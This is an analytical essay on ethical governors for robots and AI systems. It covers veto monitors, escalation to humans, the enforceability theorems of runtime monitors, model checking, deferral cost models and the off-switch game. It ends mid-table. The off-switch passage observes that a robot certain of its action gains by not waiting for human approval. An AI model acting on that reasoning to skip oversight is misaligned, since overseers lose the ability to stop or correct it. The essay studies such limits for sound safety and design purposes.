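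A governor can therefore be more reliable than a soldier under decent rules and more dangerous under bad ones. How much this matters depends on how often soldiers disobey bad rules. Matthias gives examples of brave individuals, but the Army survey Arkin cites suggests that many soldiers would not even report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

### Applying a rule takes judgement

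Even if the army is honest and the rules are good, somebody still has to decide whether a rule fits the situation. Philosophers ask whether ethics can be written down completely as rules, a question they call codifiability. Another of the Kosovo rules, which Sharkey takes from Matthias's discussion, illustrates the difficulty. It allowed soldiers to use "minimum force", up to opening fire, against a person who was unlawfully endangering life or about to do so, if they had no other way to prevent it.

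Imagine that a man is walking towards a house with a can of petrol. To apply the rule, a machine would have to settle each of these points:

| Part of the rule | What the machine would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Unlawful act | Is he an arsonist, or does he live there and own a generator? |
| About to commit it | What does he intend to do when he reaches the door? |
| Endangers life | Is anybody inside? |
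| No other way to prevent it | Would he stop if someone shouted? |
| Minimum force | What is the least that would stop him in time? |

In Arkin's format, each of these would be a true-or-false statement, and the governor would join them with "and", which is trivial. All the difficulty is in the code that determines whether each statement is true. As Sharkey notes, this would require a good deal of interpretation and an understanding of people's intentions.

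*Sensibility in applied ethics*, which builds on the work of the philosopher Julius Moravcsik, generalises the point. It argues that a set of rules is always an incomplete guide to action because it lacks a "misapplication-correcting sensibility". In one of its examples, a girl of about ten works out the cost of a carpet on a pocket calculator and puts the decimal point in the wrong place. She has followed the steps she was shown, but the absurd total does not bother her because she has no feeling for what a carpet costs.

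A programmer could add a rule that rejects carpet bills above a certain sum. That rule could also fail, perhaps by rejecting a legitimate bill for a hotel, and would then need another rule about hotels. The argument is that this never ends, because each rule about how to apply rules must itself be applied, and a module that has only rules can only use another rule to do that.

It's a strong argument against the claim that a finite rulebook could guarantee right action in every situation, but a much weaker one against a governor with a narrow job. Arkin told Robohub that the logic behind his systems need not be deep "because it is so explicit in many cases". That seems right for a ban on attacking a hospital marked on a map, and a module that enforced only such bans could still save lives. It doesn't hold for a requirement to use minimum force. Arkin also told Robohub that he thought the framework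 could extend to service robots, but the laws of war are unusually well written, and nobody has comparable rules for reminding a patient to take her pills.

Developers could instead let the machine learn to judge. Sharkey cites the psychologist Bertram Malle, who thinks norms are too subtle and context-dependent to program in advance and would have robots learn them from stories, conversations and human correction. Jahn and colleagues, however, mention Delphi, which other researchers trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from the public. It predicted people's verdicts accurately but also showed systematic biases. A governor that used a learned component to interpret the difficult words in its rules would inherit such biases, and its explicit logic would not remove them.

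These difficulties make hard cases harder to decide. A good enough observer could find out whether the man with the petrol is an arsonist. A governor can also pass such a case to a human if it can detect that the rule does not clearly fit, though detecting this also takes judgement.

### What a veto cannot avoid

Strict dilemmas are a different problem, because even an impartial governor that applied every rule perfectly would face them. Take the care home that promised a patient never to report on her and now finds her in danger and too confused to choose. Let A be reporting the danger and B be keeping quiet, and let O mean "ought to". Philosophers have a standard way to show why some of them think such a case is impossible:

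1. O(A) and O(B).
2. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).
3. If O(A and B), then it is possible to do A and B together.
4. It is not possible to do A and B together.

These four lines cannot all be true. Many philosophers reject the first and say that the weaker duty no longer applies once the stronger one outweighs it. On that view, the home faces a hard case but has done nothing wrong once it correctly decides to report.

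Bernard Williams rejected the second line. He thought that a person can be bound to do each of two incompatible things without being bound to do both, and that the duty she fails to meet leaves a remainder, which a decent person feels as regret and may have to answer for. If the home reports, it still owes the patient an explanation, an apology and perhaps some way to rebuild her trust. If it stays silent and the patient is hurt, it owes her far more.

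Someone who denies that strict dilemmas exist can answer that regret doesn't prove otherwise, since a surgeon may regret the pain of an operation that was entirely right. The disagreement is hard to settle by comparing feelings. But both sides can agree that the home should explain itself to a patient who relied on its promise, so the dispute matters less for the design of a governor. If a module deletes the lower-ranked duty as soon as it has ranked the two, no record remains to prompt that explanation.

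The dispute matters to whoever chooses the module's logic. If a programmer builds in the second and third lines as axioms, the module cannot represent a strict dilemma. When the facts trigger both duties, it derives a contradiction, and it can continue only if a ranking removes one of the duties.

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a dilemma need not mean anything is wrong with the rules. She considered a set of rules consistent if people could obey them all in some possible circumstances. "Keep your promises" and "report danger" meet this condition, and they conflict only because of what the home promised and what then happened. She concluded that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts are rare, which for the care home means not making the promise.

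Once the collision has happened, a veto offers no escape from it. The argument takes three steps:

1. In a strict dilemma every available option breaks a binding requirement, and doing nothing is one of the options.
2. A veto leaves the machine with one of those options.
3. So the machine breaks a binding requirement whether or not the governor vetoes.

This argument is valid, and one can resist it only by denying that strict dilemmas occur. It also reveals another flaw in the steam comparison. Matthias complains that the word "governor" suggests that morality consists in correcting deviations from a "reference ethical action". An engine has a set speed at which the error is zero, but in a strict dilemma no such action exists. The Mechanical Conscience filter of Batzorig and colleagues, which adds up weighted breaches of norms, would give every option a positive score. It would still return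 the option with the best balance, and unless someone had set it to report the remaining score, its output would look the same as in a case without any breach.

A veto can do harm in milder cases too. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a couple who have been drinking at home. An argument turns violent, and the woman runs to her car, but its built-in breathalyser detects alcohol and stops the engine from starting. The lock is a governor with a single rule, and it has applied the rule correctly. Whether she should drive is a hard question that depends on both how drunk she is and how much danger she is in, and the lock cannot detect the danger.

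Machines have also failed by not choosing. Sharkey describes an earlier experiment in which Winfield's group programmed a robot to keep other robots, again standing in for humans, out of a hole. When two of them headed for the hole at once, the rescuer had no way to rank them and sometimes dithered between the two paths. Marcus discussed almost the same case, in which a rescuer can save only one of two identical twins. A coin toss would stop the dithering and be a perfectly good way to choose, but it would not give the rescuer a reason to save one twin rather than the other.

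### What asking a human can add

When the governor escalates a strict dilemma to the nurse, she often has different options from the robot, so she may not face the same conflict. If she too can only report or stay silent, then on Williams's view she does some wrong either way.

A dilemma depends on what the person or machine in it can do. The robot can only send a message or not send one, but the nurse can sit with the patient in her room until the danger has passed, which may both keep the promise and protect the patient. An escalation that produces a new option may remove the dilemma altogether. In the breathalyser case, a car that called an emergency operator could get the police sent out, giving the woman a hope of help that didn't depend on driving.

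Escalation can also bring in authority the robot lacks. Someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it, but the robot can't reason its way to the same release. In the care home, the right person to ask is therefore the patient, if she is lucid, or whoever she has chosen to speak for her. A nurse without the authority to waive the promise can only decide to break it. Designs that escalate to "the operator" ignore this difference.

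Better information can settle a hard case, but in a strict dilemma it can only show which wrong is worse.

The remaining issue is that if something is still owed after either choice, somebody has to answer for it. The nurse can tell the patient why she broke the promise, listen to her anger and be held to what she says next. A robot can print an apology, but the home would still have to take responsibility for it. This is probably the best reason to involve a human in a strict dilemma, though it leaves the nurse answering for a wrong that she did nothing to bring about.

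All these benefits depend on having time to wait for a human's answer. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr about a combat robot that detects the muzzle flash of a gun and fires back at once. If it waited for a human to consider the morality of each shot, the enemy would have moved. He calls the human in the loop a diversion, partly because the people who set up such systems leave the human with no interest in contradicting the machine. He offers no evidence for this as a general claim, and a care home at night allows much more time for decisions than a battlefield. But the machine does nothing while the governor waits for an answer, and in a strict dilemma doing nothing is one of the wrong options.

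### Keeping machines out of the situation

Some critics conclude that developers should stop trying to build moral machines. Sharkey sees two responses to the current state of the art: to keep working on robots that behave ethically, or to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence and social understanding. She sees merit in both but thinks the second is more responsible. Her main evidence is how little the working systems can do. Winfield's robots guard a hole, the Andersons' program decides about medicine reminders, and Arkin's group tested its governor only in constrained simulations.

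Sharkey also doubts that better engineering will be enough. She cites the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who argues that morality grew out of the way mammals care for their kin and feel pain at being shunned. A robot has no living body and cannot care even about itself. Sharkey also cites the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who doubts that morality needs empathy but thinks moral judgement needs emotions. If they are right, robots will not become moral judges soon. But a governor can block an action without making a moral judgement, as a guard on a lawnmower does, so the argument counts mainly against letting the machine decide cases its rules do not cover.

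van Wynsberghe and Robbins go further and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Their case rests on a distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role there. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly is in such a situation, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack, works with life and death, but the operator makes the decision. They conclude that machines can be useful in such places without any moral reasoning, and that designers should make them safe and call them safe.

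The distinction is useful because it shows that robots won't necessarily have to make hospital ethicists' decisions just because they work in hospitals. But the moral role is hard to keep as small as the two critics would like, because somebody has to set the confidence level at which Corti alerts the operator, and that choice trades missed heart attacks against false alarms. Their breathalyser is an even better counterexample. They present it as a warning about machines that try to prevent misuse, but an ignition lock is an ordinary safety device with no ethical reasoning, and it harms the woman because it cannot take her reasons into account. Avoidance would mean leaving the lock out of the car, which would put other drivers at risk.

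Arkin's claim that robots could behave better than soldiers counts against keeping robots out of combat, because civilians would be less safe if soldiers did the same job worse. Matthias replies that every shop has some shoplifters, yet nobody suggests that only machines should do the shopping. The comparison is weak because shoplifters don't kill anybody. His stronger point is that soldiers who sometimes commit crimes also sometimes refuse to.

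Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that one cannot call a machine a better moral reasoner without a standard of moral truth, and that philosophers do not agree on one. They add that people who hand their moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. The first objection is weaker than they suppose, because people can agree that shooting prisoners is wrong without agreeing on a theory of ethics, and a robot that never did it would be better in that respect. But this would not show that the robot can resolve a dilemma. Arkin compares how often soldiers and robots break clear rules, and a robot could break them far less often than soldiers do and still be unable to choose between two rules that conflict.

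The philosopher James Moor made a more general case for building ethics into machines. As Sharkey sets out his scheme, he distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

| Kind | What makes a machine one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its use has ethical consequences | Robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the use of enslaved boys |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design makes it behave well | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
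| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical considerations and acts on them | None yet, in Moor's view in 2007 |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and can justify them | An adult human, with consciousness and free will |

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents. He argued that people want machines to treat them well, that more powerful machines need more powerful ethics, and that programming ethics would teach people something about it. He expected the main obstacle to be a lack of common sense, because a robot cannot avoid harming people unless it knows what can harm them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that programming ethics would not teach people about human morality, because people do not reason by ethical theories. This objection does not address Moor's other two reasons.

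According to Moor, explicit ethical agents should be able to handle a variety of situations, work out what to do when principles conflict, and justify the result persuasively. Sharkey considers whether Arkin's governor qualifies, since it stores its constraints explicitly, but suggests that it may instead be an implicit agent, like a cash machine. The governor can report which rule led to a veto, but its designers settled every conflict between its rules in advance.

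### GRACE and the AI therapist

GRACE, the design that Jahn and colleagues presented in January 2026, is the most developed reply to these objections. It aims at much of what Moor asked for, and it does not need a complete rulebook at the start. Its Moral Module permits actions, its Decision-Making Module chooses among them, and its Guard checks them. When the machine behaves wrongly, a Moral Advisor outside it states what it should have done and why, and the Moral Module adds that reason to its store. The advisor may be a single overseer, a committee of experts, a set of publicly agreed principles or a mixture of these.

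Each entry in the store is a default, a rule that holds unless a stronger one defeats it. The store is a triple ⟨R, D, <⟩, where R contains kinds of fact that count as reasons, D contains defaults that lead from such facts to types of action, and < ranks the defaults. The ranking is partial, so it may leave some pairs unordered. Jahn and colleagues take this approach from the philosopher John Horty and stress that a stronger reason overrides a weaker one without eliminating it.

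Their worked example is a hypothetical AI therapist, which they do not mean as an endorsement of using AI in psychotherapy. It starts with two defaults and later acquires a third:

| Default | If the program finds that | It has a reason to | Ranked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | Information is sensitive | Protect it | Nothing |
| δ₂ | The patient has expressed a wish | Follow it | δ₁ |
| δ₃ (added later) | Harm is foreseeable | Report it | δ₁ |

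A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so δ₁ applies, but δ₂ does not because he has expressed no wish. The Moral Module therefore permits only actions that protect his location. The Decision-Making Module cannot send help without revealing the location, so it proposes doing nothing. The Guard confirms that this would not disclose his location and approves it.

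Every module has worked as designed, and the patient is on his way to the park. The advisor now objects that the program should have reported the danger because it was foreseeable. The Moral Module checks what it had permitted and traces the fault to its own store. It adds δ₃ and ranks it above every default that applied in the criticised case, here only δ₁. If the same message arrives again, the program has to report the danger.

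Learning from an advisor's feedback handles a hard case better than a fixed rulebook does. Nobody had to foresee the message, the correction is a single readable line, and a critic can dispute that line without retraining anything. This partly answers the codifiability argument, because the advisor supplies the sensibility that the rules lack. But the advisor responds only after the program has decided, so unless someone has thought of the case beforehand, one patient has to go without help before the program learns to help the next. The feedback is also not an escalation, because the program doesn't stop and wait for an answer.

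In the next message, the patient adds a request not to intervene, so all three defaults now apply. Protecting his location (δ₃) and following his wish (δ₂) both conflict with reporting (δ₁), and both rank above it. Neither δ₂ nor δ₃ ranks above the other, so the Moral Module permits both, and the Decision-Making Module has to choose between them.

In the worked example, the module chooses to call for help because this fits its goal of giving good therapy. The Guard would reject the call if the number did not belong to an emergency service. It would accept silence too. If the developers had given the module a goal that rewarded keeping patients in conversation, it might have respected the patient's wish for that reason, and GRACE would have allowed it.

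Calling both actions permissible is also a moral claim, and the absence of a ranking does not support it. The ranking could be missing because either choice is acceptable, or because one choice is right and nobody has told the program which, as in a hard case. It could also be missing because both duties bind, so that each choice wrongs the patient. GRACE gives the same output in all three situations, although the first calls for a free choice, the second for a question to somebody who knows, and the third for an apology afterwards. It does store the defeated reason, as Williams would want, but none of its modules later acts on it.

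The advisor can close the gap by objecting if the program stays silent. By the procedure of the first correction, δ₃ would then also rank above δ₂. That would settle the case of the patient in the park, but it would also decide many others. For example, a patient who says she will probably drink too much at her sister's wedding, and asks the program not to tell anyone, has also described a foreseeable harm and expressed a wish. The program would have to report her. The advisor could not fix this by simply ranking δ₂ above δ₃, because a strict ranking cannot run in both directions. He would have to give a narrower reason, such as that the harm is minor, and somebody would then have to define "minor". The codifiability problem would return, but dealing with it one case at a time is easier than having to solve it in advance.

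Jahn and colleagues suggest that GRACE's action-choosing component could in principle challenge the store of reasons, although the Moral Advisor would always make the final decision. They also mention that a more advanced version might ask the advisor to settle disputes between modules over what a norm means. In the published design the machine resolves unranked conflicts itself, but a developer could have it send those to the advisor too.

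GRACE has had little testing. It has two proof-of-concept programs, one for an agent that learns by trial and error and one for language models. As of January 2026, the group was still building the full version. The group planned to measure how much the moral guidance slows the machine and reduces its performance, how reliably the machine keeps to its constraints in new situations, and how well it takes advice from real human overseers. The group did not mention plans to test what the Decision-Making Module does when the reasons leave it free to choose.

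## What can be proved about vetoing and about asking a human

Critics of ethical governors mostly argue from examples, such as the man with the petrol can. Computer scientists have proved more general results, which hold whatever rules a governor contains. Many of these come from computer security, where engineers use "monitors", components that watch a program and stop it before it breaks a rule. A governor that can only permit or veto is a monitor. There are fewer theorems about asking a human, but a short calculation shows when asking is worthwhile.

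### Rules that a veto can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has information about past steps and the one about to happen, but none about the future or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. He proved that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

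1. A single run of the program is enough to tell whether the program broke the rule.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions "safety properties", meaning that some bad thing never happens. In symbols, a rule P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

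σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run and τ is any continuation. "Never give the patient a drug that she has refused" qualifies, because the robot breaks the rule at a definite moment and cannot undo it. "Treat her as you would have treated a richer patient" fails the first condition, since one run does not show what the robot would have done for somebody else. "Warn her at some point" fails the second, because a later warning can always put things right.

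A monitor can also keep a record of what has happened. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that permits sending and moves to one that forbids it as soon as the program reads a file. A care robot's governor could use the same two states to stop the robot from messaging relatives after it opens a patient's medical record.

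Two monitors running together enforce both of their rules, so engineers can write a long list of prohibitions as separate small modules. A monitor that is stricter than necessary still enforces the original rule, and in the extreme case, a governor that never lets the robot move enforces every prohibition.

Researchers therefore usually require a monitor to be both sound and transparent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker explain in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves alone any behaviour that already obeyed. The robot that never moves has a sound governor but not a transparent one, so a proof of soundness alone is no evidence that a governor is useful.

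These results also assume that the monitor detects every relevant event and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep in its code, and that whoever writes the rule has to find them all. A ban on telling the family about a refused pill would have to cover e-mail, a shared calendar and a remark while the patient's son is in the room.

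### Why a veto cannot warn a patient

Schneider also considered a rule that once an online shop's customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this by stopping everything else the seller tries to do. But the seller can still keep the money and do nothing, and halting him doesn't help the customer.

The same applies to a robot that sees a patient take a double dose. Its governor can veto every action except warning her, but if the controller never proposes a warning, the governor has nothing to let through.

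A monitor that only halts programs cannot enforce a duty to warn someone, even if the duty has a deadline. A rule that she must not go ten minutes without a warning is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment and nobody can undo it. But halting the robot does not prevent the violation, because the clock keeps running after the robot has stopped.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made this precise by separating the events that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A controllable event is one that the monitor can prevent, such as a login. A clock tick is only observable. They compared two rules:

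| Rule | Can a halting monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units | Yes: it counts the ticks and blocks logins until enough have passed |
| A delivery must follow every request within three time units | No |

The proof for the delivery rule is short:

1. After a request and three ticks, nobody has broken the rule yet, so the monitor must let the run continue.
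2. If a fourth tick comes before a delivery, the run breaks the rule.
3. The monitor cannot prevent a tick.
4. So no halting monitor can enforce the rule.

Schneider's conditions were necessary but not sufficient, so Basin and colleagues gave conditions that are both. They showed that a halting monitor can enforce a rule if and only if three conditions hold: every breach results from an event that the monitor could have prevented, a computer can always decide whether a run has complied so far, and the system complies before it has done anything.

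*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies this theory to safeguards around AI systems. According to the paper, a safeguard can suppress only events the system controls, and can decide only on information it observes. A care robot's governor might therefore enforce "never give her the wrong pill", but it can't enforce "she never comes to harm", because the woman the robot cares for may fall or become ill whatever it does.

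A governor can do more if it can also start actions. Ligatti and colleagues proved that monitors able to insert actions as well as suppress them can enforce every safety property and some rules that are not safety properties. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) divides events into those that an enforcer can suppress, those it can cause and those it can only observe. In one of its examples, taken from European data-protection law, a company has 30 days to delete a user's data after she asks. An enforcer that can trigger the deletion can wait for the company to act and, if it hasn't, delete the data just before the deadline.

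This guarantee depends on speed. The interval t between two clock ticks has to satisfy

t > δ_S + 2δ_C + δ_E

where δ_S is the longest time the system needs to report an event and carry out a command, δ_C is the longest time a message takes in one direction, and δ_E is the longest time the enforcer needs to decide. Hublet and colleagues built a tool on this basis and found that it could enforce all the rules in their data-protection case study in real time.

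A governor with its own loudspeaker could therefore guarantee that the robot plays a warning within ten minutes of a double dose, but not that the patient hears it, since she may be asleep or may have taken out her hearing aid.

Software for controlling AI agents often lacks even this much. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that Rego and Cedar, two languages for writing such controls, cannot express obligations. It proposes attaching duties to permissions instead. For example, an agent may install software only if it accepts a duty to notify the company's head of information security. The control layer permits the installation and passes the duty to the agent along with the result, so the software is installed before the agent has notified anyone.

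Escalation combines a prohibition with a duty. A governor can guarantee that the robot doesn't carry out a referred action until the nurse approves it, because that is a prohibition. If the governor has its own connection to her phone, it can also guarantee that the question is sent. But it can only observe her reply, so it can't guarantee that she answers before the patient gets worse.

### What model checking has proved about governors

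Even if a governor's rules are enforceable, its program may apply them wrongly. Model checking is one way to find out. A tool works through every possible execution of the program, or of a model of it, and checks whether a stated property holds in each, whereas ordinary testing samples only some executions.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied this method to ETHAN, an agent that chooses between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. A separate planner supplies the plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or one of the Rules of the Air. ETHAN then ranks the plans by an ethical policy that depends on the context. Dennis and Fisher report that model checking established that ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is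 worse under the policy.

This guarantee is useful, especially in an emergency where every plan violates something, but it takes the planner's labels as given. If the planner labels a crowded field as empty and ETHAN lands the aircraft there, ETHAN has still followed its policy and the theorem still holds.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied the controller of the hole-guarding robot from Winfield's experiments. The controller simulates the outcome of each available action and discards all but the best ones for the humans. They rebuilt it in a small simulated world, a grid of five squares by five with a hole in the middle. At each time step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They checked these properties:

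| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot always reaches its goal | Proved |
| The humans never fall into the hole | Not provable, because in some situations the hole lay between the robot and a human |
| If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in | Proved for each human |

They also calculated how often each human fell. The first never did, but the second fell with probability 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the nearest safe square to its goal, and from there the hole was in the way. The grid was much cruder than Winfield's physical set-up, so this figure doesn't predict how real robots would behave. But it shows that a conditional guarantee can mean little in practice. The program satisfied the last property in the table, yet the second human still fell in most runs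 because the robot had no safe path to her.

The group then checked the controller's ethical component without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. The tool checked all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, cases. It proved, for instance, that the component selects an action that leaves a human in the hole only if every other action would do so too.

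Another of these theorems is that the component selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative would put the human or the robot in the hole or cause a human to collide with something. So the robot will destroy itself to avoid bumping into somebody, however lightly. Model checking confirmed that the program followed its policy, but the policy was too simple. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language could not express exceptions to the order of priority, such as letting a robot come too close to a person to prevent its own destruction.

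They also list other limits. The component rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. It evaluates only one action ahead, so it may lead the robot into a situation where every available action is unethical. It also depends on the accuracy of its simulator and on somebody else to decide the priorities.

Deciding what to prove is partly an ethical question. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask which properties a machine-ethics system should have, given that some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They argue that asking the people affected for their values isn't enough to guarantee that the system is correct. A model checker can prove that a robot keeps a care home's promise of secrecy in every execution, but it can't determine whether the robot should keep that promise when the patient is in danger.

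### Learned behaviour and undecidable questions

ETHAN has explicit rules that a tool can work through, but a machine that has learned by trial and error has a trained policy, a function that scores possible actions. Neufeld and colleagues leave this policy unchanged and add a "normative supervisor". At each step, the supervisor uses a logic of obligations and permissions to work out which available actions comply with a set of norms, and the machine picks the compliant action with the highest score.

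Developers can change the norms without retraining the machine, and they can inspect how the supervisor reached its conclusion. Like ETHAN's, the guarantee is conditional. If the description of the situation is correct, the permitted actions follow from the norms, but the logic cannot establish that the description is correct.

A more basic limit applies to any governor that has to predict what a program will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) used this "halting problem" to construct an artificial situation in which one of a robot's two options is clearly better, but no algorithm can reliably determine which. The core of such an argument goes like this:

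1. Suppose that a governor could decide, for any program, whether running it would ever cause harm.
2. Take any program Q. Write a new program that runs Q with its outputs disconnected and, if Q ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly if Q stops.
4. The governor could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

The argument is valid, but it rules out less than it seems to. A monitor can let a program run and halt it before a harmful step, without having to predict whether the program will ever cause harm. This works as long as the monitor can recognise and prevent that step.

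Engineers can also restrict themselves to rules that a computer can handle. Basin and colleagues proved that if a machine with finitely many states can express a rule, an algorithm can always determine whether the rule is enforceable, although the computation may be very demanding. They also proved that no algorithm can do this for every rule in a richer class that requires an unlimited memory stack. A governor could also veto any action it cannot verify, but it would then block some harmless ones.

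Undecidability is also no reason to prefer asking a human. Nobody has a method for telling whether an arbitrary program will stop, so the nurse would be no better able to tell than the governor.

### Judging whole sequences of actions

Batzorig and colleagues object that governors judge actions one at a time or over short plans, whereas small deviations can add up to something unacceptable. Their *Mechanical Conscience* framework therefore keeps a running total, which they call mechanical guilt:

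G = Σ γᵗ Ψₜ

Here Ψₜ measures how badly the machine breaches its norms at step t, and γ, which is at most 1, gives later steps less weight. In the look-ahead version, the machine chooses actions that maximise its expected reward minus β times the expected breaches over several future steps. This could keep a robot from entering a position with no acceptable way out, which Winfield's controller could not anticipate.

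They prove three propositions about the framework. First, Ψ is zero exactly when the machine satisfies every norm. Second, under mild assumptions, the filter that corrects single actions always has a best action to choose. Third, when the machine chooses optimally, raising β never increases its expected guilt. None of these guarantees good behaviour, because guilt can stop falling while it is still well above zero.

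The running total also doesn't detect harm that results from individually harmless steps. If no single step breaches a norm, every Ψₜ is zero, and so is their sum. A robot that politely reminds a patient six times an hour would have no guilt unless somebody had written a norm limiting the number of reminders. Schneider's kind of monitor could enforce that norm too, because it can keep a count.

A simulation by Batzorig and colleagues illustrates how much depends on the norms. Four simulated agents cross a shared space to reach private goals:

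| Norms in force | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Norms for each agent separately | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Also a minimum distance between pairs | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Also a penalty for deadlock | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from adding the norm about distance, which describes what the group was counting. The framework depends on people being able to specify such norms in advance, which its designers list as a limitation.

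### When a question is worth its cost

If a governor can ask a human, it has to decide when to do so. Suppose a patient asks the care robot for a sleeping pill, and the controller proposes to hand it over. The governor estimates a probability p that this is impermissible because the pill would react badly with another drug. Let L be the loss if she takes a harmful pill, b the loss from withholding a harmless one, c the cost of asking the nurse, including the delay, and e the probability that the nurse answers wrongly. The expected costs are:

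| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | pL |
| Block | (1 − p)b |
| Ask | c + e(pL + (1 − p)b) |

If L = 100, b = 10, c = 2 and e = 0.1, the expected loss from asking is 3 + 9p. This is less than the expected loss from acting if p is above 3/91 (about 0.03), and less than the expected loss from blocking if p is below 7/19 (about 0.37). All the numbers in this example are invented.

| p | Act | Block | Ask | Cheapest choice |
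|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 3.1 | Act |
| 0.2 | 20 | 8 | 4.8 | Ask |
| 0.7 | 70 | 3 | 9.3 | Block |

With these losses, the governor should block the pill without asking when it is most uncertain, at p = 0.5, because a harmful pill is ten times worse than a sleepless night. Most of its questions should be about pills that are probably fine.

At e = 0.4, asking is never the cheapest choice. It costs 6 + 36p, which is less than acting only if p is above 0.094 and less than blocking only if p is below 0.087. More generally, asking has its best chance at the value of p where acting and blocking cost the same, p = b/(L + b). Both then cost M = Lb/(L + b), and asking costs c + 2eM. Asking is therefore worthwhile for some value of p only if

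e < 1/2 − c/(2M)

With the numbers above, M is about 9.1 and the limit is 0.39. The governor would do better without a nurse who is right 60% of the time, even though she is more accurate than a coin toss.

A single error rate is also a simplification. A nurse who approves every request without reading it makes no errors on harmless pills but wrongly approves every harmful one. Asking her has an expected loss of c + pL, which is c more than acting without asking. Her error rate may also be higher on the cases the governor refers than on medication requests in general, because it refers only the cases that are difficult for it.

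The formula counts no loss when the governor blocks a harmful pill, so it applies to hard cases but not to strict dilemmas. It also allows the nurse only a yes or a no, so it undervalues asking her when she can think of a third option, such as warm milk and a conversation.

### Related models of deferring

C. K. Chow worked out a simpler version of this problem for machines that recognise patterns. Suppose that both kinds of mistake cost 1 and the human is never wrong. Acting then costs p, blocking costs 1 − p and asking costs c. The machine should ask whenever c is smaller than both of the others, which is the same as

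max(p, 1 − p) < 1 − c

The module should ask a human when it isn't confident enough in either answer, and the penalty for asking, c, determines how confident it has to be. If c is more than a half, it should never ask.

Chow's rule does not account for human error. In "learning to defer", researchers train a system to predict where the human is likely to do better than the machine, so that e varies from case to case. Such a system might refer questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist and answer those about lost glasses itself. It might also decide a case itself when its confidence is very low, if the human has usually been wrong about similar cases. That could reduce the total number of mistakes, but the patient would lose the person who could explain the decision to her.

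The off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is about whether a machine has any reason of its own to let a human stop it. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. It is unsure of U, the value of its action to the human. Acting is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth 0. If the human permits the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

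E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So waiting is at least as good as either alternative. For the sleeping pill, let U be +10 if the pill is harmless and −100 if it isn't, and let p = 0.2 be the probability that it isn't. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the nurse permits the pill only when it is harmless.

This result is attractive because the robot accepts supervision without a rule that forces it to. But the advantage of waiting over acting is pL, which falls to zero as the robot becomes certain that its action is fine. If the human sometimes errs or asking has any drawback, a robot that is certain expects to do better by not waiting. A governor that vetoes every unapproved action does not depend on the robot's uncertainty in this way, though one that refers only risky cases to a human depends on its own uncertainty.

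### Rare risks and false alarms

Whether escalation works overall also depends on how rare the risky actions are. Take another set of invented numbers. A robot proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are risky. A detector flags 90% of the risky ones and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones:

| | Risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 497.5 | 542.5 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,452.5 | 9,457.5 |

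The operator gets about 543 alerts, of which 45 are real, or one in twelve. If she stops the action in 80% of the real alerts, she prevents 36 of the 50 risky actions. The other 14 go ahead, nine because she approved them and five because the module didn't ask her about them.

Now add the invented losses from the sleeping-pill example, and let the operator be wrong about 20% of the harmless alerts too:

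| Policy | Risky actions that go ahead | Harmless actions blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
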